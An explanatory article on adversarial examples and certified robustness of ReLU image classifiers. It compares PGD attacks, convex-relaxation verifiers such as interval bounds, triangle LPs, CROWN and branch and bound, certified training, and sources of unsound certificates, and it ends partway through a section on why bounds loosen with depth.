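# Empirically robust and certifiably robust neural networks: convex relaxations and training for verifiability

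## Attacks, worst cases and provable bounds

An image classifier built from a neural network can change its answer when every pixel of its input shifts by an amount too small for a person to see. Researchers call inputs altered in this way to change the answer adversarial examples, and they call a network robust if its answer stays the same under such small shifts. Some researchers train networks to withstand attacks, which are computer searches for damaging inputs, and judge the networks by how often the attacks fail. Others try to prove mathematically that no damaging input exists within a stated range. Some networks resist every attack tried on them, but standard proof methods can prove almost nothing about their robustness. Networks that can be proved robust usually classify ordinary images less accurately.

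Attacks drastically reduce the accuracy of an unprotected network. In a tutorial by Locus Lab, the group behind one of the early proof methods, a standard network correctly classifies 95% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. When an attack can change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, accuracy falls to 0%, though the altered photograph of a frog still looks like the same frog.

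### The margin and its minimum

The networks in question are mostly ReLU classifiers. Each layer takes the vector z that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b. A ReLU ("rectified linear unit") then replaces every negative entry with zero. With ẑ for the value that enters a ReLU and z for the value that leaves it, a layer computes

ẑ = W z(previous) + b,  z = max(0, ẑ).

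The last layer has no ReLU. It produces one score for each class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score.

The inputs to guard against are usually those in the ℓ∞ ball around an input x₀, which contains every input x whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε, the perturbation radius. For images, each pixel may change by up to ε, independently of the others.

For an input whose correct class is y, the margin over a rival class j is the score of y minus the score of j. The network is robust at x₀ if

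min over rivals j, min over x in the ball, of [score of y at x − score of j at x] > 0.

The margin is a linear function of the last layer's inputs, so we can fold the subtraction into that layer's weights and get a network with one output for each rival class. Robustness at an input then depends only on whether the minimum of these outputs over all allowed perturbations is positive.

The ReLUs make the minimum margin hard to compute. Without them it would be easy, because the ball is convex and the matrix multiplications are linear. But the pairs (ẑ, z) that satisfy z = max(0, ẑ) form a bent line, which is not a convex set, so a descent method can stop at a point that is not the minimum. An attack finds a low point that may not be the minimum, an exact method finds the minimum, and a relaxation computes a provable lower bound on the margin.

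### Searching for a bad input

The margin at any input in the ball is at least as large as the minimum over the ball, so the smallest margin an attack finds is an upper bound on that minimum. If the attack finds an input with a negative margin, the network is not robust on that ball. If it finds none, the network may still not be robust, because the attack could have missed such an input.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works with the training loss L, a number that grows as the correct class loses ground to the others. From a starting point in the ball, PGD repeats the step

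x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL) ),

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, α is a step size, and Π moves any coordinate that has left the ball back to its edge. A one-step version with α = ε, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is cheaper and weaker. Attackers usually run PGD from several random starting points and keep the worst result.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) shows how much measured accuracy depends on the effort put into an attack. It reports several attacks on the same network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The network classified 98.8% of the unaltered test images correctly, 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

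Mądry and colleagues trusted PGD because, when they started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. For an image of an eight at ε = 0.1, 200 PGD steps with 10 restarts found no input that a small, seemingly robust network misclassified, but exhaustive search found a permitted change that turned the prediction into a two.

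### Deciding the question exactly

For any particular input, each ReLU is either on (it passes its value through) or off (it returns zero). If the on/off pattern is fixed for every ReLU, the network is linear. Linear programming, the minimisation of a linear function under linear inequalities, can then determine in polynomial time whether any bad input produces that pattern. The difficulty is that a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns.

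It is unlikely that any method avoids this blow-up in general. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, stated that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which places it among problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. Their proof had gaps. It guessed a bad input without showing that one with a short description must exist, and its encoding of true and false as real numbers let in solutions that matched no logical assignment. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired both and sharpened the result. The problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, so neither depth nor a large number of classes is to blame. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, on the other hand, it becomes polynomial. (Strictly, it is the search for a bad input that is NP-complete. The complementary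 task of certifying that there is none is coNP-complete, as the course notes *Lecture 12* (2019) put it.)

These are worst-case results, and exact solvers do succeed on real networks. A common approach gives each ReLU a switch a that must equal 0 or 1. If l and u are known lower and upper bounds on the value entering the ReLU, four inequalities reproduce it exactly:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ ẑ − l(1 − a).

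A general-purpose solver for mixed-integer programs can then search over the switches. Only unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, need a switch. When l and u are both positive the ReLU is always on, and when both are negative it is always off. The search time depends largely on the number of unstable neurons. The networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each. Solvers have improved greatly since then, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) still describes hard instances as often infeasible to solve within a reasonable computing budget.

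### Bounding the minimum from below

A convex relaxation replaces the exact constraints with a larger convex set, which contains all the activations the network can produce and some it cannot. The minimum margin over this set is therefore no higher than the true minimum. If it is positive, the true minimum is positive too, and the input is certified. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the point where the minimum occurs may not correspond to any real input.

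A verifier is an algorithm that tries to prove robustness at an input. It is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it always reaches a decision given enough time. A relaxation by itself is sound but incomplete, so it may fail to reach a decision, an outcome the lecture notes call "maybe".

The simplest relaxation is the box, also known as interval bound propagation (IBP). It keeps one lower and one upper number for each neuron. Gowal and colleagues write the interval as a centre μ and a radius r, and an affine layer turns these into

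new centre = Wμ + b,  new radius = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. An input that can move by r, multiplied by a weight w, moves the output by at most |w|r, and in the worst case all these movements add up. The ReLU then clips both ends at zero, so the interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice. Its weakness is that it treats the neurons of a layer as if they could take their extreme values independently, although they all depend on the same input. Folding the margin into the last layer removes a little of this slack: when two class scores share a neuron, separate bounds on the scores would let that neuron be high in one and low in the other.

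The triangle relaxation is tighter. For an unstable neuron with bounds l and u it imposes three inequalities:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ ẑ,  z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of z against ẑ, these inequalities enclose the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set containing the kinked line between l and u. Letting the switch a in the mixed-integer encoding take any value from 0 to 1 gives the same triangle. Stable neurons need no relaxation because they are linear. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) combine the inequalities with the affine layers and the ball into one linear program for each rival class. If every program has a positive minimum, no permitted change can alter the prediction.

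The bounds l and u must be computed, and loose bounds make the triangles large. Box propagation computes them quickly. The notes *Lecture 13* (2019) describe a more careful but much slower method, which solves two linear programs for each neuron, layer by layer, using the relaxation of the preceding layers. Semidefinite programs give another relaxation that is usually tighter but takes even more computation.

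Even the triangle relaxation can fail to certify a point where the network is clearly robust. In its tutorial, Locus Lab trains a network with 100 hidden ReLUs to separate twelve points in the plane, then solves the linear program for the square around each point. This certifies eight points. Three others cannot be certified because the network's decision boundary runs through their squares. The last square lies visibly on the correct side of the boundary, but the linear program fails to certify it. Because the network has only one hidden layer, l and u are as tight as possible for each neuron taken separately, so the failure comes from the triangle relaxation.

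### Linear bound propagation, and branch and bound

Linear programs with a variable for every neuron are slow for large networks. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a faster method, CROWN, which bounds each unstable ReLU between two lines. The upper line is the sloping top edge of the triangle, and the lower line is z = αẑ, with α between 0 and 1. The paper sets α to 1 when u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. CROWN works backwards from the margin, replacing each neuron's value with the lower line where its coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative. The result is a linear function of the input, c·x + d, that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over the ball is c·x₀ + d − ε(|c₁| + |c₂| + …). With the same l and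 u, this bound cannot be tighter than the one from the triangle's linear program, because the two lines enclose a region at least as large as the triangle. But CROWN needs no solver and runs well on graphics processors. Later versions adjust α by gradient ascent to raise the bound.

Branch and bound turns an incomplete verifier into a complete one. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier exact methods, including Reluplex, are instances of it. The algorithm first computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole problem. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the problem in two, either by halving the range of one input coordinate or by treating the "on" and "off" states of an unstable ReLU as separate cases. It then bounds each part, discards those with positive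 bounds and splits the rest again. If it finds an actual input with a negative margin, the property is refuted and the search ends. Splitting on ReLUs guarantees that the search finishes, because the relaxation is exact once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, but the number of parts can grow exponentially before then. Plain CROWN is poorly suited to branch and bound because it cannot use the information that a particular neuron is on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, added that information through one adjustable multiplier for each split neuron. They reported verification up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programs.

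### A network small enough to work by hand

Bunel and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs and two ReLUs, and it suits all of these methods. Recast as a classifier, it gives the correct class a constant score of 5 and the rival a score of p + q, where

p = max(0, x₁ + x₂),  q = max(0, −x₁ − x₂).

The margin is 5 − p − q. The input is (0, 0) and the radius is 2, so x₁ and x₂ each range over [−2, 2].

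Box propagation starts with centre (0, 0) and radius (2, 2). Both rows of the weight matrix have absolute values (1, 1), so the input to each ReLU has centre 0 and radius 4, giving the interval [−4, 4]. Clipping at zero gives [0, 4] for both p and q. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 5 − 4 − 4 = −3, which is negative, so box propagation cannot certify robustness here. No input reaches this bound, because p and q could both be 4 only if x₁ + x₂ equalled both 4 and −4.

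Both neurons are unstable, with l = −4 and u = 4. The top edge of the triangle gives

p ≤ 4(x₁ + x₂ + 4)/8 = (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2  and  q ≤ (−x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the inputs and leaves p + q ≤ 4. The margin is therefore at least 5 − 4 = 1, which certifies the input. CROWN makes the same substitutions and gets the same bound. Unlike the box, both methods preserve the fact that the second neuron's input is the negative of the first's.

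The bound is also exact here. The input (2, 2) gives p = 4 and q = 0, and so a margin of 1, which means the minimum can be no higher than 1. (Bunel and colleagues print −3 as the refined lower bound on their output, −p − q, but it should be −4, the value at this same input.) From almost any starting point, PGD ends either at that corner or at the opposite one, (−2, −2), where q = 4 and the margin is also 1. But if PGD started exactly on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, both ReLUs would receive zero and standard software would assign them a slope of zero, so PGD would not move from its starting point, where the margin is 5.

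Box bounds can succeed when combined with branch and bound. Halving the range of x₁ gives each half a box bound of 5 − 4 − 2 = −1, which is better but still too low for a proof. Halving the range of x₂ as well produces four squares. On the square where both inputs are positive, q is always zero and p is at most 4. Where the signs differ, p and q are each at most 2. All four squares have a bound of 1, which completes the proof with seven box computations instead of one.

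### Three accuracies

Repeating such tests over a set of labelled images gives three different numbers for the same network and radius. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which a named verifier proves that no permitted change alters the correct prediction. True robust accuracy, the share classified correctly under every permitted change, lies between them and is usually unknown:

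certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Certified accuracy is at most true robust accuracy, which is at most accuracy under attack. The ordering follows from what happens on each image: a sound verifier never certifies an image if an allowed change causes misclassification, and no attack can succeed if no such change exists. True robust accuracy doesn't depend on the choice of attack or verifier. For the same network, a stronger attack lowers accuracy under attack, and a stronger verifier raises certified accuracy.

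Gowal and colleagues trained an MNIST network for box verification. At ε = 0.1, box bounds alone certified 97.08% of the 10,000 test images. A mixed-integer solver, given ten minutes per image and backed by a linear program when time ran out, certified 97.77%. The network classified 97.89% correctly under PGD attack. True robust accuracy therefore lies between the last two figures, which differ by only twelve images. The gap is usually wider on harder datasets and for networks trained in other ways.

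### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training data small. Mądry and colleagues put the worst case inside the average:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. If the inner maximum were small for every image, no permitted change to any image could fool the network. Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification, so training has to use a substitute.

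Adversarial training uses an attack to approximate the inner maximisation. For each batch of images, it runs PGD from a random starting point, then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem offers some justification for this. For smooth functions, the gradient taken at a true inner maximiser gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maximisers, so the support for the method is mainly experimental. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training. Small networks trained this way predicted the same class for every image, but larger ones did better. Their best CIFAR-10 network of 2017 kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, against 87.3% on unaltered images. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered images.

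Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because PGD may not find the worst perturbation. This bound can be small even when the true worst-case loss is large, and Kaulen and colleagues caution that networks trained this way may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks. Certified training instead minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss.

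## Which models count as robust, and which as certifiable

Accuracy under attack, true robust accuracy and certified accuracy each describe a single network, but they can also sort networks into sets. Fix a labelled test set, a radius ε and an accuracy threshold τ, such as 90%, and let "model" mean an architecture with particular values for all its weights. An attack A and a verifier V then pick out three sets:

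- E(A), the models that classify at least a share τ of the images correctly under attack A;
- R, the models that classify at least a share τ correctly under every permitted change;
- C(V), the models for which V certifies at least a share τ.

If V is sound, these sets are nested:

C(V) ⊆ R ⊆ E(A).

The classes are nested because a model's certified accuracy is never higher than its true robust accuracy, which is never higher than its accuracy under attack. So if certified accuracy reaches τ, the other two do too, whatever the data, architecture or training.

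C(V) may not contain all of R. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that their method may flag harmless inputs as well as adversarial ones. An attack errs in the opposite direction. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that a search that classes an input as robust whenever it finds no adversarial example will never reject a robust input, but may accept one that is not robust.

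Zhang (2021), in *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, draws a similar picture for a single input, with three boxes around an image. The smallest box shows the radius that a verifier can certify, the middle one shows the true safe radius, and the largest shows the distance at which an attack succeeds. The boxes show different radii for one network, whereas the sets above contain different networks at a fixed radius.

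### Two networks and two thresholds

*From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of Kolter and Mądry's 2018 tutorial, trains two similar MNIST networks, both empirically robust but only one certifiable with box bounds. The first, trained adversarially, has an accuracy of 97.2% under PGD at ε = 0.1, but box bounds certify none of its test images. The second, trained to minimise a loss computed from its box bounds, classifies 94.9% of the unaltered images correctly and has an accuracy of 92.2% under PGD and a certified accuracy of 90.3%.

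With τ at 90%, the second network belongs to all three sets. The first belongs to E(PGD) but not to C(box), and these numbers don't establish whether it belongs to R. With τ at 95%, the second network belongs to none of the sets, because it misclassifies too many unaltered images, while the first stays in E(PGD). Membership also depends on the radius. At ε = 0.0001, a thousandth of the original radius, box bounds certify 97.4% of the test images for the first network.

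Without a threshold, the sets would include useless models. For example, if a network's last-layer weights are all zero and its biases favour the digit three, its scores never change, so box bounds are exact and certify every image of a three, about a tenth of MNIST, at any radius. Some papers, including *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020), define robustness as an unchanged prediction, right or wrong, and by that definition this constant network scores 100%. The threshold therefore has to apply to correct predictions and exceed the share of the most common class. Training can produce constant networks by accident. According to the tutorial, if box-bound training starts at the full radius of 0.1, the network collapses to equal probabilities for all ten digits and never recovers.

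### Models that survive attacks without being robust

R can be much smaller than E(A). In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately built models with this gap. They generated random inputs with random labels and, for half of them, chose a perturbed input near the edge of the surrounding ball. They then trained small networks to misclassify the chosen inputs while resisting PGD everywhere else. Across 26 networks, PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks, both failed to find 206 of the chosen inputs.

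One of these convolutional networks is evaluated on 20 inputs at ε = 0.5. The attacks fail on all 20, but ten have a known counterexample, so accuracy under attack is 100% while true robust accuracy is at most 50%. The planted counterexamples are hard to find because the misclassified regions around them are tiny. Zhou and colleagues measured this in two networks, with radii of 0.5 and 0.2, and found that the average distance from a planted counterexample to a correctly classified input was below 0.001 in both. They trained the networks for this outcome, so the experiment proves that such models exist but gives little evidence of how often ordinary adversarial training produces them.

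### One function, many sets of weights

In exact arithmetic, whether a model belongs to R depends only on the function it computes. Whether it belongs to C(V) depends on the weights as well, and a network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show it. Let x range over [−1, 1] and let the margin be

f(x) = 1 + k·ReLU(x) − k·ReLU(x).

The two ReLUs are separate neurons with the same input, and their contributions cancel. The margin is therefore 1 for every x and k, so the network is robust.

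Box propagation bounds each ReLU's output by the interval [0, 1]. To compute a lower bound, it sets the first neuron to 0 and the second to 1, which gives 1 − k. No single x produces both values, but box propagation ignores the fact that the neurons share an input.

The triangle relaxation does retain that information. With l = −1 and u = 1, each ReLU output z must satisfy z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z ≤ (x + 1)/2. For a given x, the two outputs can differ by at most (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x), which is largest at x = 0, where it equals 1/2. The lower bound is therefore 1 − k/2.

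| k | True minimum | Box bound | Triangle bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |

The box and the triangle both certify the network at k = 0.5, only the triangle does at k = 1.5, and neither does at k = 3. CROWN's result depends on the slope α of its lower line. With α at 0 or 1, the values the original method allows, the bound is 1 − k, no better than the box. With α at 1/2, the bound rises to 1 − k/2 and matches the triangle. Branch and bound certifies the network for every k, because the margin becomes exactly linear once each ReLU has a fixed state.

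So certifiability is a property of the weights and not of the function, although some changes to the weights don't affect it. For example, doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes neither the function nor the box and triangle bounds.

Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, applies the same idea to larger networks. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), it takes a network and a property and makes stable neurons unstable, producing an equivalent network on which the property is harder to verify. Any neuron that is always on can be replaced with unstable ones, because its value v satisfies v = t + ReLU(v − t) − ReLU(t − v) for any number t. Choosing t inside the range of v gives two unstable neurons and leaves the output unchanged.

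### Each verifier has its own set

If a relaxation allows only combinations of activations that a looser one also allows, its minimum margin is at least as high, so it certifies everything the looser one does. The triangle relaxation, started from box bounds on each neuron, allows only activations that the box also allows. Hence C(box) ⊆ C(triangle), and the k example at 1.5 shows that the second set is strictly larger. A complete verifier with unlimited time certifies all of R, which is the largest possible set.

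Two relaxations built on different principles can each certify models that the other cannot. For the margin 0.5 + ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], box propagation gives the exact minimum, 0.5, and certifies the model. The original CROWN replaces the ReLU with the line z = x, because u is at least |l|, and fails with a bound of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. On the toy network with margin 5 − p − q, the box bound was −3 and the CROWN bound was 1, so only CROWN certifies it. The same happens with trained networks, where two published certificates each fail on the network trained for the other. One remedy is to run both methods and accept a proof from either. If both are sound, the combination is too, and it certifies every model that either one certifies.

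Verifiers also give different results on real images. Jia and Rinard trained an MNIST network and sampled 32 test images that MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, had certified at ε = 0.1. CROWN certified 29 of them. They then dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, and CROWN certified none of the dimmed images.

A more recent comparison comes from the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual contest between verifiers, which included 60 robustness questions about six networks produced by certified training. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound, proved robustness in 27 cases, NeuralSAT in 16 and PyRAT in 6. SuperSimple, a baseline that uses CROWN with fixed and then optimised slopes but never branches, proved none. The proposer chose the questions to cover a wide range of difficulty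 for α,β-CROWN, so these counts are not certified accuracies, but they show that results for the same models depend on the verifier.

For a complete verifier, the definition of certifiable includes the time limit. One of the six networks, a wide CIFAR-10 model, has a certified accuracy of 60.28% at ε = 2/255 when α,β-CROWN is limited to 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on another 14.33% of the images, so true robust accuracy could be from 60.28% to 74.61%. With τ at 65%, this model is outside C(V) at that time limit, but it might be inside C(V) at a longer one.

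### Three meanings of "small"

The inclusions do not determine how much of R a verifier can certify. The claim that C(V) is small is empirical, and its meaning depends on what one counts.

The claim is usually that ordinary and adversarial training produce few certifiable models. The 2018 tutorial calls virtually all relaxation-based methods vacuous on networks trained without taking the bounds into account. Locus Lab calls the linear program far too loose to be useful on typical networks trained on real data, and Zhang describes incomplete verifiers as usually too weak for adversarially trained models. These statements date from 2018 to 2021 and concern relaxations without branching, and there were exceptions even then. For example, CROWN did well on Jia and Rinard's undimmed images, although it was not used to train the network. However, that network was small, and its training combined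 PGD with a loss term that favours stable ReLUs, which make a network easier to verify with any verifier.

One can also count weight settings, but the space of weights is infinite, so this requires a probability distribution. Random initialisation is a natural choice. Random weights almost never classify well, so even E(A) has a tiny probability under that distribution, and the useful measure is the fraction of R that lies in C(V). Two facts about box bounds constrain this fraction but don't determine it. First, box bounds vary continuously with the weights, so if a model's certified margins are all strictly positive, every model with sufficiently similar weights has the same certificates. C(box) therefore has positive volume whenever it contains such a model. Second, the k example shows that the rest of R can have positive volume too. Adding a cancelling pair of neurons with a large k to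 a robust model makes the box bounds useless without changing the function, and after small changes to the new weights the model is still robust and the bounds are still useless.

The answer also changes if we count functions. A function counts as certifiable if at least one choice of weights computes it and passes the verifier. The constant function 1 is certifiable because the setting k = 0 passes, no matter how many other weight settings for it fail. A verifier could in principle reject most robust weight settings without excluding any function. Determining which functions certifiable networks can express requires theorems rather than tests on trained networks. Evidence that PGD training rarely produces networks in C(V) therefore does not show that certifiable networks are rare among all weight settings, or that they can express only a few functions.

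### When a certificate is false

The inclusion C(V) ⊆ R holds only if V is sound, and real verifiers are programs that can contain errors. Zhou and colleagues used their planted counterexamples to look for such errors, since any verifier that certifies an input with a known counterexample must be wrong.

Test cases with planted counterexamples exposed a bug in both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Both verifiers computed their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which mishandled average pooling. This operation slides a window across an image and replaces the values in each window with their mean. The library assumed that the window always moved by its own width, and it produced wrong bounds without warning when a network used a different step. On one network with nine planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN, splitting on ReLUs, wrongly certified all nine inputs, while PyRAT certified none. The library's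 developers used the test cases to fix the bug, and both verifiers adopted the correction.

In another case, at the VNN-COMP 2023 competition, a verifier called Marabou reported proofs for every question in a benchmark of vision transformers. No participant could refute any of them, but the results later turned out to be unsound. Zhou and colleagues tested the same version on two transformers of their own, and it certified 19 of 20 inputs with known counterexamples. Marabou's developers suspect its interaction with an external solver, but nobody has established the cause.

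Rounding can break the inclusion even when the code works as intended. Verifiers usually reason about real numbers, while networks run on floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Jia and Rinard exploited this difference using their dimmed images, whose certified margins were barely above zero. For each one, they had MIPVerify find a permitted image with a nearly minimal margin. They then made random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of that image, staying within the radius, and kept the changes that lowered the margin computed in floating point. They did this for 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five ways of computing convolutions. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified input that MIPVerify had ruled out. Winograd convolution on a graphics processor, the fastest but least precise method, accounted for 32 of the 82.

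The dimming made these cases somewhat artificial, since few natural images lie so close to the limit of what a verifier can certify. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), however, reports an adversarial example inside the certified radius of an unaltered test image. Jia and Rinard warn that adding a safety margin, for instance certifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because a network's weights can amplify rounding errors to any size.

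The k example shows how large the discrepancy can be. With k = 2²⁴ and x = 1, the network computes 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴. In single precision, evaluating from left to right, 1 + 2²⁴ rounds to 2²⁴, so the result is 0. In double precision it is 1. A complete verifier using exact arithmetic would correctly certify a margin of 1 for the mathematical function, but the single-precision program outputs 0.

Szász and colleagues turned this effect into an attack. They constructed networks that detect the precision or the order of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the output of the deployed versions. Careful rounding inside the verifier does not prevent this, because it only makes the bounds valid for the network in exact arithmetic, and the deployed program may add the same numbers in another order. The inclusion C(V) ⊆ R therefore holds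 for a bug-free verifier that controls its own rounding, provided that R refers to exact arithmetic. For the inclusion to cover deployed programs, either the verifier must model their precision and order of operations, or the network's values must be rounded coarsely enough that the order no longer matters.

It is hard to measure how often current verifiers issue false certificates, because the right answer to a difficult question is generally unknown. When two VNN-COMP entrants disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample, so a false proof goes undetected if nobody finds a counterexample. In 2026 the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples that satisfied the input limits only approximately. Under the old rule, a proof and a counterexample for the same question could both count as correct.

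Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 questions. They list 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for a new tool called Agate, but these counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false verdicts. Agate's developer attributes its poor results partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Vibecheck, a verifier written with the AI coding tool Claude Code, finished second with no listed errors. The contest now includes some questions with known answers, among them a version of SoundnessBench, and the organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to supply proofs of their robustness claims.

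## Why bounds are loose on networks not trained for them

A verifier's lower bound on the margin is often far below the true minimum when the network was trained without regard to the bound. The gap comes partly from boxes, which treat neurons as independent, and partly from the triangle relaxation, which allows outputs that an unstable neuron cannot produce from its input. Both errors can grow from layer to layer.

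### Boxes lose the cancellations

Consider a network with 100 inputs, two linear layers of 100 units each, and no ReLUs. Every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, with the sign chosen at random, and each input can move by up to ε.

A unit in the first layer can change by at most 100 × 0.1 × ε = 10ε. This bound is exact because each input can move in whichever direction raises the unit's value. Box propagation repeats the calculation for the second layer with 10ε in place of ε, which gives 100ε.

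The true figure comes from multiplying the two weight matrices. The effect of one input on one output is a sum of 100 products, one for each hidden unit, and each product is 0.01 or −0.01. Most of these cancel, since a sum of 100 random signs has an average absolute value of about 8, so the average effect is about 0.08. When all 100 inputs move in the worst direction, the output changes by about 100 × 0.08 × ε = 8ε. The box radius of 100ε is therefore about 12 times too large. The output could change by 100ε only if every hidden unit reached its extreme at the same input, but different units reach their extremes at different inputs.

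Linear bound propagation, the method behind CROWN, gives the exact answer here because it multiplies the matrices before it takes absolute values. The network has no ReLUs to relax, so all the error comes from box propagation. If the output is a margin that equals 1 at the original input, the network is robust up to a radius of about 0.125, but box propagation certifies it only up to 0.01.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, derive the general rule. With weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the two radii are

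true radius = |W₂W₁| ε,  box radius = |W₂| |W₁| ε,

where the bars replace each entry with its absolute value and ε stands for a vector with ε in every position. They call the ratio of the true radius to the box radius the tightness. It is 1 when the box is exact and close to 0 when the box is useless. For weights drawn from a normal distribution, the expected true radius divided by the expected box radius is about 0.125 at a width of 100 and 0.056 at a width of 500. It falls in proportion to one over the square root of the width, and exponentially with depth. In the ±0.1 network, each further layer would multiply the box radius by ten while the true change stayed near 8ε. Smaller weights would not help, because they shrink both radii equally.

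The box is exact in a two-layer linear network only if all the paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign. Mao and colleagues show that, in a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and no zero weights, this condition allows only 199 of the product matrix's 10,000 signs to be chosen freely. Random weights almost never satisfy it.

They also measured tightness in trained ReLU networks, using perturbations so small that no ReLU switches on or off, which excludes any error from unstable neurons. For a four-layer convolutional network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, tightness was 0.001 at a training radius of 2/255 and 0.007 at 8/255. The box bounds were thus about a thousand times too wide in the first case and more than a hundred times too wide in the second. The same architecture trained on its box bounds reached 0.803 and 0.977, respectively. Tightness as low as that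 of the PGD networks helps explain why box bounds certified none of the test images for the adversarially trained network in the 2018 tutorial.

### The gap at an unstable neuron

CROWN and the triangle's linear program handle linear layers exactly, so their errors begin at the unstable ReLUs. At ẑ = 0 the real neuron outputs 0, but the triangle's sloping upper edge allows any value up to

−ul/(u − l),

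which is positive because l is negative. This is the largest vertical gap between the triangle's upper edge and the ReLU, and it shrinks to zero at both ends of the interval. With l = −1 and u = 1 it is 0.5. With l = −0.1 and u = 1 it is only 0.09. The most damaging neurons are those with a wide input range centred near zero.

The lower edges of the triangle coincide with the ReLU, so the relaxation loses something only where a higher activation reduces the margin. In a network with one hidden layer, let cᵢ be the weight of neuron i in the margin. For a given input x, the lowest margin that the linear program allows is

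true margin at x − sum of |cᵢ| × gapᵢ(x),

where the sum runs over the unstable neurons with negative cᵢ, and gapᵢ(x) is the height of the triangle above the ReLU at that neuron's input. The program then minimises this expression over x. A hundred unstable neurons with inputs in [−1, 1] and weights of −0.1 can lower the bound by up to 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5, if a single input brings all of them to zero.

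The triangle relaxation can give an exact bound even when neurons are unstable, as it does for both neurons in the toy network with margin 5 − p − q. The relaxed margin reaches its minimum at the corner (2, 2), where both neurons are at the ends of their intervals and the gap is zero. In general, the bound is exact if the real network can produce the activations at which the relaxed problem reaches its minimum (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020, *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers*).

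### Errors grow with depth

The bounds l and u for a deep neuron come from relaxations of the layers before it. If those relaxations are loose, the interval [l, u] is too wide, which enlarges the triangle and can make a stable neuron look unstable.

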